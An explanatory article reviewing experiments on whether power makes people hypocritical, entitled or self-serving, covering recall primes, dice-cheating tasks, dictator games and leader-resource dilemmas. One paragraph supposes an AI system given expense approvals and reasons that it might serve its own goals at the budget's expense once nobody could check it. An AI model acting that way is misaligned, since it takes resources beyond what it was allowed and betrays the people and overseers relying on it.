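# Moral hypocrisy, entitlement and accountability in the effects of power

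## What do moral hypocrisy, entitlement and accountability mean in research on power?

Since the 1970s psychologists, joined later by economists and management scholars, have run experiments on whether holding power makes people take more for themselves and judge others more harshly than they judge themselves. The suspicion that power corrupts is much older. Its best-known wording, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from a private letter that the historian Lord Acton wrote on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican priest who held a chair of church history at Cambridge. *Power and corruption*, in the magazine First Things, recounts that Acton had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton had objected.

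Acton and Creighton quarrelled about how historians should judge the dead. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), Acton refused to judge "Pope and King unlike other men", with a presumption in their favour. He argued that any presumption should be against holders of power and grow with their power. He complained that historians would hang an assassin of no rank yet spare Elizabeth I, who, if the reports are true, asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. No court could try a queen, so he thought "historic responsibility" had to make up for the lack of legal responsibility. Creighton replied four days later that people in great affairs hold a representative position, and that wrongdoing for the sake of an institution is not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself. But he conceded that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of men, and that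 there is usually a point below which they cannot sink with impunity. The two men largely agreed about how rulers behave but disagreed about whether to judge them by a softer standard than everyone else.

### The terms

Much of the later research depends on a few terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. One is power, defined here as control over outcomes that other people care about. A manager who approves her team's expense claims has power because her staff want their money back and she decides whether they get it. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, sorts definitions of power into three families: influence over other people, control over outcomes that they value, and a role that a group recognises because it serves the group's ends. Defining power as influence is awkward because influence depends on how the other party reacts. The manager cannot influence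 a clerk who would rather lose £40 than plead for it, but she still controls whether the clerk gets the money.

Discretion is the range of choices a person may make without anyone else's consent. For example, an employee might be free to approve any claim under £200 but need a director's signature above that. Her discretion is unchecked when nobody can detect, penalise or reverse her choices.

Several well-known definitions include discretion in power. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) defines power as having "the discretion and the means" to enforce one's will over others. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) defines it as the ability to control resources, one's own and others', without social interference. On either definition, an auditor who could overrule the manager would reduce her power, so it is hard to distinguish the claim that power corrupts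 from the claim that a lack of checks corrupts. On the narrower definition, power and unchecked discretion can vary separately. For example, a manager who rules on a thousand claims a year under a strict auditor has a lot of power but little unchecked discretion.

Legitimacy is the belief, held by the manager or by others, that she rightfully holds her position. She may have won the job in open competition and also be the owner's niece, and she and her staff may disagree about which fact matters. Entitlement is the belief that she deserves more, or may do more, than other people. The two beliefs often occur together, but a manager can think her appointment proper and still feel bound by the same hotel limit as her staff. She feels entitled if she thinks her long hours have earned her a better room than the policy allows. If she then charges the room to the team's budget, her behaviour is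 self-serving, because she gains from her position at the expense of the group she leads.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can attach consequences to them. It depends on what the manager believes, whereas a check is part of the company's procedures. If she wrongly believes that head office reads every claim, she is accountable in this sense even though her discretion is unchecked. She is subject to a check but is not accountable if head office audits her secretly. Experiments on accountability mostly change what people expect, while reforms of real institutions usually change the procedures as well, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

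### Hypocrisy and how to measure it

Moral hypocrisy means holding others to a stricter moral standard than oneself, whether in judgement or in conduct. A person can be immoral without being hypocritical. Suppose the manager pads her own claims, says openly that everybody does it, and approves her staff's padded claims. She is dishonest, but she applies one standard to everyone. If she rejects their padded claims while padding her own, she is also a hypocrite. The reverse pattern, judging oneself more strictly than others, is called hypercrisy.

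Researchers measure hypocrisy in two ways. The first is to ask people what is acceptable, then give them an opportunity to do otherwise. This captures real behaviour, often with real money, but a rating of how wrong cheating is and an amount of money taken are on different scales, so researchers cannot subtract one from the other to calculate the size of the hypocrisy. People's stated standards may also change. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online collection of annotated excerpts, quotes an experiment in which the economists Rustichini and Villeval (2012) asked people what would be a fair division in three bargaining games, had them play the games for money a week later, and then asked again. Players adjusted their principles to fit what they had done, mainly those who had behaved more selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position. An experimenter who asked about standards only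 afterwards would therefore underestimate hypocrisy, especially among the powerful.

The other way is to compare judgements of oneself with judgements of other people. Participants rate how acceptable some offence would be, say on a scale from 1 to 9, if they committed it or if somebody else did. Write A(self) for the first rating and A(other) for the second. The measure is the difference:

H = A(self) − A(other)

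A positive H is hypocrisy and a negative H is hypercrisy. If managers rated their own padded claim at 6 and a colleague's at 4, H would be 2. The ratings can be subtracted because they use the same scale, but the offence is usually imaginary and the answer has no consequences for the participant. When the experimenter asks different people the two questions so that no one notices the comparison, H is the difference between two group averages and can't show whether any particular participant is a hypocrite.

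A change in either rating can produce the gap. Power might make people more lenient with themselves, or it might only make them harsher on others, in which case hypocrisy would rise with no increase in wrongdoing. Sturm and Antonakis report that Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky found both effects together, so the two ratings need to be examined separately before anyone takes H as a sign of corruption.

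### How laboratories create power

Outside the laboratory, people with power differ from people without it in many other ways. Sturm and Antonakis point out that easily corrupted people may be the ones who seek office. If so, researchers can learn little about the effects of managing by surveying corrupt managers. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random, which they can do in several ways.

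The easiest method to run is the recall prime. Participants write about a time when they had power over someone, while a comparison group writes about being under someone else's power or about something neutral, such as what they did yesterday. The study usually cited for this method is by Galinsky and colleagues, who used it in two of their three experiments. People who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan in the room. In a later test with a common fund, they were more likely to act, whether that meant taking from the fund or giving to it. The method can show the effects of a feeling of power carried into an unrelated situation, but not the effects of controlling other people, since the participants control nobody. Another long-standing concern is that participants guess what the study is about and play along.

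Word puzzles are meant to produce the same feeling with less risk that participants will guess what is being studied. Participants find or unscramble words, some related to power, and never learn that power is the subject. In a variant, the experimenter seats some participants in a high-status person's chair. These methods activate the idea of power, which is even further from actually having power.

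Assigned roles come closer. In their first experiment, Galinsky and colleagues had 32 students and university staff fill in a leadership questionnaire, then named some managers and the rest builders. The managers were to direct the building of a Lego model, set the standards, and write a private evaluation that would determine how a $15 bonus was split between the builders and themselves. The builders could not evaluate the manager. Before any building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's 10. Taking a card improves the poor odds of that hand. Twelve of the 13 managers took one, compared with 11 of the 19 builders. The experimenter then announced that time had run out, so no manager divided the money.

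That procedure gave the managers legitimacy and nearly unchecked discretion as well as power. The experimenter told them that their questionnaires showed they were the best suited for the role, though chance had decided it, and the evaluation was private. Any of these factors, or their combination, could explain a difference between managers and builders. Other role experiments vary the control itself. In a study that Guinote describes, Fiske and Dépret told some participants that their opinion of internship applicants would carry a 30% weight in the final decision and told others that it would carry none.

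The last method gives participants real control over payouts, usually through a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. The experimenter can change how many people the divider's choice affects, which options are available, and whether a profitable option reduces the total for everyone else. Sturm and Antonakis favour this approach because the stakes are real and the instructions don't have to mention power. An experimenter can also tell every divider what the group considers appropriate and see who ignores it. The method is limited by the research budget, and dividing a small sum once is very different from a career in management.

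Researchers disagree about how much the choice of method matters. Guinote writes that the various manipulations generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that such agreement would not show that the primes work. This seems right, because participants who are playing along could change their behaviour in the same direction as participants who are really affected by power. For questions about self-serving leaders, studies with real payouts should count for more, because participants can lose something only in those studies.

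### Two explanations

Many of these experiments draw on the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. People with power have more rewards around them and more freedom, which activates the behavioural approach system, the processes that move a person towards things they want. People without power meet more threat, punishment and constraint, which activates an inhibition system that works rather like an alarm. Keltner and colleagues infer that people with more power have more positive feelings, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and act with less inhibition. On this account, our manager notices the good restaurant before she notices the spending limit. Guinote agrees that power activates the approach system, but argues that power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal is salient, which is often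 not pleasure and may be the duties of the job.

The theory describes what changes in people who hold power but does not explain why. One explanation is that unchecked discretion leads to corruption. Anyone who wants something and can take it at others' expense without having to answer for it has a reason to take it, even without a special appetite for power. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which means that people decide differently when they do not bear the full consequences of their decisions.

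The other explanation is that natural selection gave humans a motive to pursue status and dominate rivals, and that power corrupts by releasing it. Keltner et al. (2008) base a model of social power on studies of primates, which gives the idea some support. But an evolved motive need not be a corrupting one. Guinote reports the view that power emerged because it helped groups to keep the peace, organise rituals and move together, and a drive to lead could be as old as a drive to exploit. The explanation therefore works only if the motives that power releases are self-serving.

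Acton's letter is consistent with both. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority corrupts them further.

The two explanations' predictions differ most clearly when circumstances change, such as when the company starts auditing the manager. If unchecked discretion was the cause, her self-serving claims should fall as the chance of detection and the penalty rise, and should return if the audits stop. If an evolved drive was the cause, the audits would block one way of acting on it but leave the motive intact, so she should look for other ways or try to get the auditor under her control. This test is limited because a merely calculating manager would also move to whatever the auditor cannot see. Stronger evidence for a drive would be a manager humiliating claimants when it gains her nothing or even leaves her worse off, which is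 hard to explain by discretion alone.

The same reasoning applies to hypocrisy in judgement. Participants gain nothing by condemning a stranger's imaginary offence, and those who have only written about past power have none to abuse during the experiment. If the results of such experiments hold up, they need a further psychological explanation, which could be a learned sense of entitlement as easily as an inherited drive.

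Now suppose the company replaces her and keeps the same procedures. If the discretion explanation is right, her successor should behave much as she did. If the drives explanation is right, the successor's behavior should depend heavily on trait dominance, a lasting disposition to assert oneself over others and seek control of them. The explanations overlap somewhat here too, since people differ in how much they want money, and a discretion theorist can allow for that. But the discretion explanation cannot easily account for a large difference in behavior between people who face the same temptation and want its proceeds equally.

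Finally, suppose the company hands the approvals to an AI system. If corruption comes from discretion, a system with goals that the expense budget could serve would face the same temptation once nobody could check it, whatever its origins. If corruption comes from a drive that evolved among rival primates, the system should lack that drive, unless it learned something similar from human writing.

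## Do powerful people judge others more harshly than themselves?

The best-known evidence that power makes people hypocritical comes from five experiments on Dutch students in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010). The first four compared students who felt powerful with those who felt powerless, and the fifth also varied whether the power seemed deserved. Investigators later found that Stapel had invented data for many of his publications, so how far these results can be trusted is a separate question from what they would mean if they were sound.

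### Padded expenses and private dice

In Experiment 1, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Half of each group then rated whether it is morally acceptable for people to over-report their travel expenses, from 1 (fully acceptable) to 9 (fully unacceptable). The other half got a chance to cheat. They were paid in tickets for a lottery with prizes of €100, €50 and €25. To determine how many tickets they got, they rolled two ten-sided dice, which together give a number from 0 to 99. Each student rolled alone and reported the result.

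Only the student sees the dice, so the experimenter can't tell whether a particular student lied. Someone who reports 93 may well have rolled it, since one roll in ten is 90 or higher. A group's average is more informative. All hundred numbers are equally likely, so honest reports should average 49.5, which Lammers and colleagues round to 50. A single roll has a standard deviation of about 29, so the average of n honest reports has a standard error of about 29/√n. With 100 students the standard error is 2.9 tickets. An average of 60 would then be more than three standard errors too high, and somebody in the group would almost certainly have cheated. With 15 students, roughly the size of each group here, the standard error is 7.5 tickets, and an honest group would average 60 or more about 8% of the time. Even a large group's average doesn't show how many people cheated, because a few students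 claiming 99 can raise it as much as many students adding a little.

The students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = .04). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if power had no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The powerful students also rated padding expenses as less acceptable, but that difference was not significant (p = .08). Lammers and colleagues then put the two measures on a common scale and tested whether power made people stricter in judgement and laxer in conduct, which gave p = .009. The evidence for this overall pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that power made people judge more harshly.

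The experiment has no neutral group, so recalling having power may have made students cheat more, or recalling being under someone else's power may have made them more honest. Testing each group against the average expected from honest reporting would have helped a little, but the article reports only the comparison between the two groups.

A bigger difficulty is that the experiment used different acts, and different students, to measure judgment and behavior. Some students judged padding expenses, which takes money from an employer, while others could overstate a dice roll, which slightly improved their odds in a small lottery. A student could think the first act serious and the second trivial, and apply that view to everyone, without being a hypocrite. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can't be compared directly, and designed the next three experiments to avoid the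 problem.

### The gap between two ratings

Experiments 2 to 4 used 172 students and covered one offence at a time. Some students rated how acceptable it would be to commit the offence themselves, and others rated how acceptable it would be for somebody called Renee, Kim or Chris. The scale now ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable), so a high number means leniency.

The experiments created power in different ways. In Experiment 2, students played a prime minister or a civil servant in a simulated bureaucracy, then judged whether someone late for an appointment may break the speed limit on a quiet road. Experiment 3 used the recall prime again, and participants judged whether someone may leave spare-time earnings off a tax return. In Experiment 4, students solved a word-search puzzle with words related to power or powerlessness, then judged whether someone who needs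 a bicycle but can't afford one may keep a stolen one that the thief has abandoned.

For the prime ministers, the hypocrisy gap H is 7.63 − 6.33 = 1.30. The same subtraction for every group gives:

| Offence | Power | Acceptable for oneself | Acceptable for others | H | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | High | 7.63 | 6.33 | 1.30 | .02 |
| Speeding | Low | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 | not significant |
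| Tax | High | 7.57 | 6.63 | 0.94 | .03 |
| Tax | Low | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 | .03 |
| Stolen bike | High | 4.43 | 2.93 | 1.50 | .06 |
| Stolen bike | Low | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 | .04 |

The powerful students were easier on themselves than on others in all three experiments, though the gap narrowly missed significance for the bicycle. The powerless students were harder on themselves over the tax return and the bicycle. Lammers and colleagues had not expected this and coined the word "hypercrisy" for it.

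"Condemn" is too strong a word for most of these judgments. The powerful students rated other people's speeding 6.33 on average and tax dodging 6.63, both on the acceptable side of the scale's midpoint of 5. They were less permissive than the powerless students, but they disapproved only in the bicycle case.

Power raised the acceptability of one's own speeding by 0.40 points and lowered the acceptability of other people's by 1.00, so most of the 1.40-point difference in H between the high-power and low-power rows comes from harshness towards others. The corresponding figures are 0.73 and 1.07 for tax, and 1.27 and 1.77 for the bicycle. When Lammers and colleagues pooled the three experiments, both effects were significant, but the effect on judgements of others was clearly larger (p < .001, against p = .01 for judgements of oneself). If these results are right, power changes how people judge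 others more than how they judge themselves, which makes H a poor measure of corruption.

These experiments also lack a neutral group, which matters even more here than it did with the dice. Lammers and colleagues assume that people are somewhat hypocritical by default, and other research supports this. *似德非德,何以育德*, a Chinese study of moral identity that did not vary power, found that participants accepted their own transgressions more readily than other people's, whether or not being moral was central to how they saw themselves. If an ordinary person's H is already about 1, the powerful students in the table may be no different from ordinary people, and the difference between the groups would come from powerlessness making people self-critical. Lammers and colleagues argue that hypocrisy among the powerful is markedly stronger than hypercrisy among the powerless. The table shows this for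 speeding, but for tax and the bicycle the two are almost the same size. The results fit "power makes people hypocritical" and "powerlessness makes people hard on themselves" about equally well.

No student answered for both themselves and Renee, so we can't tell from H how many of the powerful students held a double standard. The questions were assigned at random, so the difference between the averages is a fair estimate of how much powerful students would favour themselves on average. But an average of 1.30 could mean that every student would go 1.3 points easier on himself, or that one in five would go 6.5 points easier and the rest would treat everyone alike. A student who had to answer both questions might also notice the inconsistency and correct it.

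People can rate their own behavior and someone else's differently while applying the same standard to both. Someone who thinks speeding is acceptable for careful drivers, and believes he is one, will rate his own speeding as more acceptable than that of a driver he knows nothing about. He may think too highly of his driving, but he is judging both drivers by the same rule. Power might widen the gap between the ratings by raising people's opinion of their own competence without changing their moral standards.

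To find a double standard in an individual, a researcher has to compare how that person treats the same act in themselves and in others. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* did this with 61 participants, who chose between earning more money while giving more electric shocks and earning less while giving fewer. On half the trials, an anonymous stranger received the shocks. At least a week later, the participants rated how blameworthy somebody else was for taking the profitable, harmful option, without knowing that they had faced the same choices themselves. Individual scores varied a good deal. The procedure did not involve power, but an experimenter could easily add a power manipulation.

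### Why power might have this effect

Lammers and colleagues attribute powerful people's strictness towards others to a feeling that they are entitled to judge. Earlier research had found that people judge more readily when they feel entitled to, and societies give the right to judge to people in powerful roles, such as judges, teachers and police officers. Someone who feels powerful may feel some of the same authority. Lammers and colleagues add that powerful people are more inclined to speak their minds, focus more on rules and make fewer exceptions. But a concern for rules can't produce a double standard by itself, because people who simply cared more about rules would be stricter with themselves too.

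Lammers and colleagues explain powerful people's leniency towards themselves using the approach-inhibition theory, which claims that power draws attention to rewards. They add that most people hold back partly because they fear disapproval, and that power makes them less sensitive to it. They think both this leniency and the harsher judgment of others stem from entitlement, the sense that one may take more than others and also tell them how to behave. They test this in Experiment 5 by having some students recall power that they had not deserved.

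The first four experiments did not measure any of these steps. The students reported how powerful they felt and what mood they were in, and mood did not differ between the groups. But nobody asked them whether they felt entitled to judge or cared what others thought. The explanation is a reasonable inference from other people's research. Later work gives some support for the link between power and entitlement. In the three studies of *Power shapes power construal*, psychological entitlement statistically accounted for differences in how people in powerful and powerless conditions understood power, but those studies did not measure double standards.

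The explanation based on rewards fits the dice task, in which a student could win €100, better than the ratings, which earned no reward. The explanation based on disapproval is hard to square with research described in *People who say they hold strong moral values often downplay their own* (Young, 2023), in which people who claimed a strong moral character were more hypocritical, particularly if they worried about their reputation. If worrying about reputation increases hypocrisy, then power should reduce hypocrisy by making people worry less. Both could be true if some hypocrites preach to look good and others preach because they think it is their place to. Lammers and colleagues' explanation requires the second kind, but their first four experiments can't distinguish the two.

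### Harsher punishment without harsher judgement

Wiltermuth and Flynn (2012), in *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, suggest that powerful people might also be hard on others because they are more certain about whether an act is right or wrong. They call this certainty moral clarity and distinguish it from how wrong someone thinks the act is.

Their first study had a neutral group. Forty-nine working adults wrote about either having power or how they had spent the previous day, then read six workplace dilemmas. In one, a colleague has secretly settled on an outside candidate for a job, and you tell two hopeful employees that she hasn't picked anyone. Participants could call each decision ethical or unethical, or answer "it depends". Those who had written about power chose "it depends" an average of 0.84 times out of six, compared with 1.54 times in the neutral group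 (p = .03). Power had made them surer of their answers, but they were not significantly more likely to call the decisions unethical, or to call them ethical.

Another study used a real person and a real misdeed. A hundred students took part in groups that each included an accomplice. The experimenters randomly assigned the students to be managers or builders in a later puzzle task, much as Galinsky and colleagues had done with Lego. The experimenter then paid everybody for a questionnaire and gave some of the accomplices a five-dollar bill instead of a one. After the experimenter left the room, the accomplice announced the mistake and kept the money. Each student then helped choose which task the accomplice would have to do, knowing only how interesting earlier participants had rated each one on a seven-point scale.

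Managers gave the cheat duller tasks than builders did, with average interest ratings of 4.75 and 5.70 (p = .04). The two groups did not differ significantly when the accomplice had not kept any extra money, so managers were not giving dull work to everyone. Managers had no special authority over the cheat, who was not on their team, and builders had the same say over the tasks, so something about being a manager made people punish more even though they had no greater means to do it.

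But the managers did not think the cheat had behaved worse than the builders did. On a scale from 1 to 7, managers rated the act's immorality at 2.27 and builders at 2.68, a difference well within chance. The managers were more certain, however, at 5.28 compared with 4.30 for the builders (p = .05). Wiltermuth and Flynn conclude that certainty explains the punishment. One of their experiments gives this some support, because words such as "definitive" and "certain" led people to recommend longer bans for misbehaving research participants. But in the study with the accomplice, students answered the questions about certainty after choosing the punishment, so they may have become certain to justify their choice.

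This conflicts with the effect on judgements of others, the larger of the two that Lammers and colleagues found. Wiltermuth and Flynn suggest that the powerful may find it easier to call an act immoral from a distance, since their own students had met the cheat while the Dutch students had only read about the person they were rating. That is plausible but untested. The reason for a harsh judgement may hardly matter to the person being judged. A manager who rejects padded claims because she is surer of herself is just as severe as one who thinks padding is a more serious offence. The experiments can't show whether she is also a hypocrite, because Wiltermuth and Flynn never asked participants about their own misdeeds.

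### Bending the principle to fit the conduct

*Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (Rustichini and Villeval, 2014), the published account of the bargaining experiment described earlier, provides the best evidence with real money on how people treat themselves. Its players, 83 students in Lyon, judged what was fair before and after playing. In the dictator game, the dictator had ten points, worth €20, to divide. The ultimatum game was the same except that the second player could reject the offer, which left both with nothing. In the trust game, the first player could send points to the second, the experimenter tripled them, and the second player decided how many to send back.

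The students moved two cursors along a bar to mark the smallest and largest shares they considered fair. Before anyone had a role, the average fair range for a dictator's gift ran from 24% to 58%. Its midpoint was 41%, well short of an equal split. The minimum hardly changed when the students imagined being the recipient. Whichever side they took, they already thought the stronger player could fairly keep more because of that strength.

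Dictators gave 17.8% on average when they played for money, though they had earlier said they would give 26.6%. The share who gave nothing rose from 15% to 34%. Afterwards the dictators put the minimum fair gift at 15.8%, down from 22%. The change was greatest among those whose gifts had fallen furthest short of their forecast. Dictators who gave a middling amount lowered their minimum by almost half, so their gifts were well above it. The 19 who gave least lowered theirs by about a third, but their gifts were still 83% below the new minimum. The most generous dictators did not change their standards significantly.

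Rustichini and Villeval call this adjustment moral hypocrisy, which they see as an attempt to keep both the money and a good opinion of oneself. It is less clear that the adjustment is hypocrisy under the definition used here. A dictator who says that 22% is fair and gives less breaks his own standard. When he then lowers the standard to 15.8%, he narrows the gap between what he says and what he does, and he becomes more permissive towards all dictators, including himself. In Lammers and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, power made people stricter with others. The two results could be reconciled if dictators would still blame another dictator for giving 16%, but Rustichini and Villeval did not ask them about a particular other person.

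Power also may not explain much of the shift. The recipients, who had no power, lowered their minimum too, from 26.3% to 20.7%. This fall of 5.6 percentage points was almost as large as the dictators' fall of 6.2. Rustichini and Villeval think that playing for real made the difference in bargaining power more obvious to both sides, though they acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of experience with the games.

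The comparison between games is more informative, because people fell short of what they had said they would do when nobody could overrule them, as the discretion explanation predicts. In the ultimatum game, proposers had said they would offer 34% and actually offered 35%, and their idea of the minimum fair offer barely moved, from 25.2% to 24.3%. Students had started with nearly the same fair range in both games, so proposers had not begun with a more demanding idea of fairness. The recipient's veto kept proposers close to what they had said, so they had little to excuse afterwards. They may have acted out of caution rather than fairness, since a low offer risked leaving them with nothing. In the trust game, where nobody can overrule the second player, none had said they would return nothing after a large transfer, but 24% did.

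The recipients' growing tolerance resembles a finding from a more recent experiment in which people contributed to a shared fund. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) examines people in power who contribute too little themselves while forcing others to contribute more, which is a form of hypocrisy in conduct. Participants generally agreed that both behaviours were inappropriate, but powerless participants who had experienced them found them less inappropriate than powerless participants who had not. Chance decided who had the experience, so the difference can't come from more tolerant people ending up under worse leaders.

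## Why would it matter whether power feels deserved?

Lammers and colleagues traced both halves of hypocrisy to a sense of entitlement. If they are right, people who hold power but believe they don't deserve it should not be hypocrites. They inferred that subordinates could restrain greedy leaders by gossiping about them, which damages the leaders' reputation and with it the legitimacy of their position. But other research suggests that leaders behave worse when they feel inadequate, disrespected or in danger of losing their position, and gossip could easily make them feel all three.

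### Recalling undeserved power

In Experiment 5, 105 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had a lot of power or very little. Half of each group was asked for a time when they were entitled to that position, and the other half for a time when they personally believed they were not. Everyone then used the same nine-point scale to judge the dilemma from Experiment 4, about keeping a stolen bicycle. Some rated keeping it themselves and others rated somebody else keeping it, which made eight groups of about 13.

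| Position recalled | Acceptable for oneself | Acceptable for others | H | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved high power | 6.90 | 5.09 | 1.81 | .06 |
| Deserved low power | 4.38 | 4.69 | −0.31 | .72 |
| Undeserved high power | 3.87 | 6.00 | −2.13 | .01 |
| Undeserved low power | 4.29 | 5.07 | −0.79 | .35 |

Students who recalled deserved power were easier on themselves than on others, although the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who recalled undeserved power were harder on themselves than on others, a pattern called hypercrisy, and their gap was the largest in the experiment.

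The most important test is whether power affects H differently when it is deserved. The powerful scored 2.12 points higher on H than the powerless among students who deserved their position, but 1.34 points lower among those who did not. The two effects differ by about 3.5 points, a significant difference (p = .01). Psychologists call this a three-way interaction because the rating depends jointly on how much power the student had, whether it was deserved, and whose offence the student was judging.

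Most of the reversal came from how the powerful students judged themselves. On a scale where higher ratings are more lenient, students who had recalled undeserved power rated keeping the bicycle themselves 3.03 points lower on average than those who had recalled deserved power, but rated somebody else keeping it only 0.91 points higher. In Experiments 2 to 4, by contrast, power had mainly affected judgements of others. In Experiment 5, the students with deserved power were no harsher on others than the students with deserved low power (5.09 against 4.69). The experiment therefore supports the idea that entitlement helps people excuse themselves, but not that it makes them feel entitled to judge others.

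Lammers and colleagues had predicted only that hypocrisy would disappear when power was undeserved. A lack of entitlement can explain why someone stops making exceptions for himself, but not why he would hold himself to a stricter standard than everyone else. One possible reason is guilt. A student writing about a position that wasn't rightfully his may remember being unfairly favoured or treating someone badly. Immediately afterwards, he has to say whether he may keep a bicycle that isn't his either. Lammers and colleagues measured mood, and adjusting for it made no difference, but they asked about happiness and sadness rather than guilt.

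The experiment also cannot separate legitimacy from entitlement, because the instructions defined a legitimate position as one the student was entitled to. Nobody asked the students whether they felt they could do more than other people.

Lammers and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause works through an intermediate step. They asked students how powerful they felt and how legitimate their position was, then added the answers to the statistical model. The three-way interaction shrank from −0.56 to −0.22 and was no longer significant. But these questions were meant to check that the writing task had changed feelings of power and legitimacy, as intended. The analysis suggests that the task worked through those feelings; it doesn't show whether they led to a sense of entitlement. The students also answered the questions about power after judging the bicycle, so their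 judgements might have influenced their answers.

Because the groups were so small and Stapel was a co-author, the finding needs support from elsewhere. *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (Lammers, Galinsky, Gordijn and Otten, 2008), an earlier article without Stapel, provides some support. It found that powerful people who consider their position illegitimate are less inclined to assert themselves and take what they want. This is hard to explain with the approach-inhibition theory in its simplest form. Undeserved power brings the same rewards and freedom as deserved power, so the two should have the same effect if only rewards and freedom mattered.

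### Leaders who take more than their share

De Cremer and van Dijk (2005), in *When and why leaders put themselves first*, measured entitlement directly. In their first study, 81 students each believed they were sharing a fund of 900 guilders (€409) with four other people. The members would take turns taking as much as they liked, but if they took more than the fund contained, everyone would get nothing. A computer told each student that they would go first and that they had been randomly assigned a role, which was leader for half of them and follower for the other half. Before choosing an amount, they rated how entitled they felt to take more than an equal share and how legitimate this would be.

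Leaders took 204.55 on average and followers took 188.41, when an equal share was 180. Leaders also felt more entitled, averaging 5.01 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.02 for followers. This difference statistically accounted for more than half of the effect of being a leader on how much people took.

The leaders had no more power than the followers, as power is defined here. Both moved first and could take the same amounts from the same fund, so greater discretion can't explain why the leaders took more. Being called leaders seems to have been enough to make them do so. De Cremer and van Dijk suggest that people expect leaders to put more work into a group and so to deserve more from it. A leader who reasons this way isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because he may think that any other leader would deserve the extra money too.

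However, the entitlement questions were close to asking students what they intended to do. Someone who had already decided to take 210 would probably say that taking more than 180 was legitimate. De Cremer and van Dijk acknowledge that leaders might have felt entitled in order to justify their choice, so they ran a second study in which they tried to change how entitled participants felt.

All 67 students in this study became leaders, supposedly by chance, after completing a questionnaire on managerial skills. Half learned that they had scored well and seemed to have the skills a leader needs, and the other half that they had not. The high scorers felt more entitled to take extra (4.93 against 4.39) and took slightly more (195.00 against 188.36).

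The low scorers still took more than an equal share, almost exactly what the followers had taken in the first study. The two studies took place in different settings, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaders who doubt their suitability lose the urge to take extra for being the leader, without becoming stricter with themselves than ordinary members are. This is closer to what Lammers and colleagues predicted for undeserved power than to what they found.

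Van Dijk and de Cremer found in *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources* (2006) that leaders who generally put themselves first took more than leaders who cared about other people's outcomes. Feelings of entitlement again accounted for the difference.

Another set of experiments seems to show the opposite. In *Leader-Follower Effects in Resource Dilemmas*, De Cremer and van Dijk (2008) had 66 students each share €9, represented as 90 points, with three supposed group members. Some believed the experimenter had appointed them leader, some believed the group had unanimously elected them, and the rest were followers. An equal share was 22.5 points. On average, appointed leaders took 30.65 points, elected leaders took 23.57 and followers took 23.54. Groups tend to see appointed leaders as less legitimate than elected ones, so here the less legitimate leaders took more.

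But an appointed leader had no particular reason to doubt himself, since the experimenter had picked him and had not suggested that he was unfit. The students never rated how legitimate they considered their own position. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a selection method that other people tend to respect less, which may be quite different from the effect of feeling like an impostor.

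Elected leaders also felt more responsible for the others than appointed leaders did (5.90 against 5.04 on a seven-point scale), even though everyone made their choice anonymously. In another experiment, De Cremer and van Dijk had leaders spend three minutes describing either social responsibility or a chair before taking their share. Appointed leaders who had described a chair took 36.32 points on average, compared with 25.13 for those who had described social responsibility. The amounts in the first group varied so much that a few very greedy students may explain its high average.

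These results suggest that a deserved position can affect a leader in two opposite ways. She may feel she has earned more than others, or that she owes something to the people who chose her. A good test score encourages the first feeling, and a unanimous vote encourages the second. If our manager got her job by outperforming the other candidates, she might think a better hotel room is only fair. If her team elected her, she might be embarrassed to charge it to their budget.

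### Leaders who feel inadequate, disrespected or afraid

In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Fast and Chen (2009) studied bosses who doubt their own ability. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment with people who held power in real life. Those who wrote about a time when they had been incompetent afterwards described themselves as highly aggressive, unless they also wrote about a value that mattered to them, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. This exercise needn't have made them feel more competent, so it probably worked by restoring their general sense of worth. Fast and Chen remark that subordinates may have the same effect by flattering their bosses excessively. However, the experiment relied on participants' own reports of aggression, and people who have just admitted one failing may be more willing to admit another.

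A boss can also be confident of her ability while other people look down on her. *The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) examines people who have power but little status, meaning respect from others. An example is a clerk who can hold up everyone's expense claims but whom everyone regards as a petty bureaucrat. According to the Kellogg School (2011), the business school where Galinsky worked, people in such roles tended to demean others. The explanation is that low status is threatening and unpleasant, and power frees people to act on what they feel. A clerk with no power over the claims might be just as resentful but would be more likely to keep it to himself.

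In later research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), the same three psychologists and Eric Anicich argue that people who mistreat others lose more of their colleagues' respect, feel even more slighted, and so enter a "vicious cycle" of conflict.

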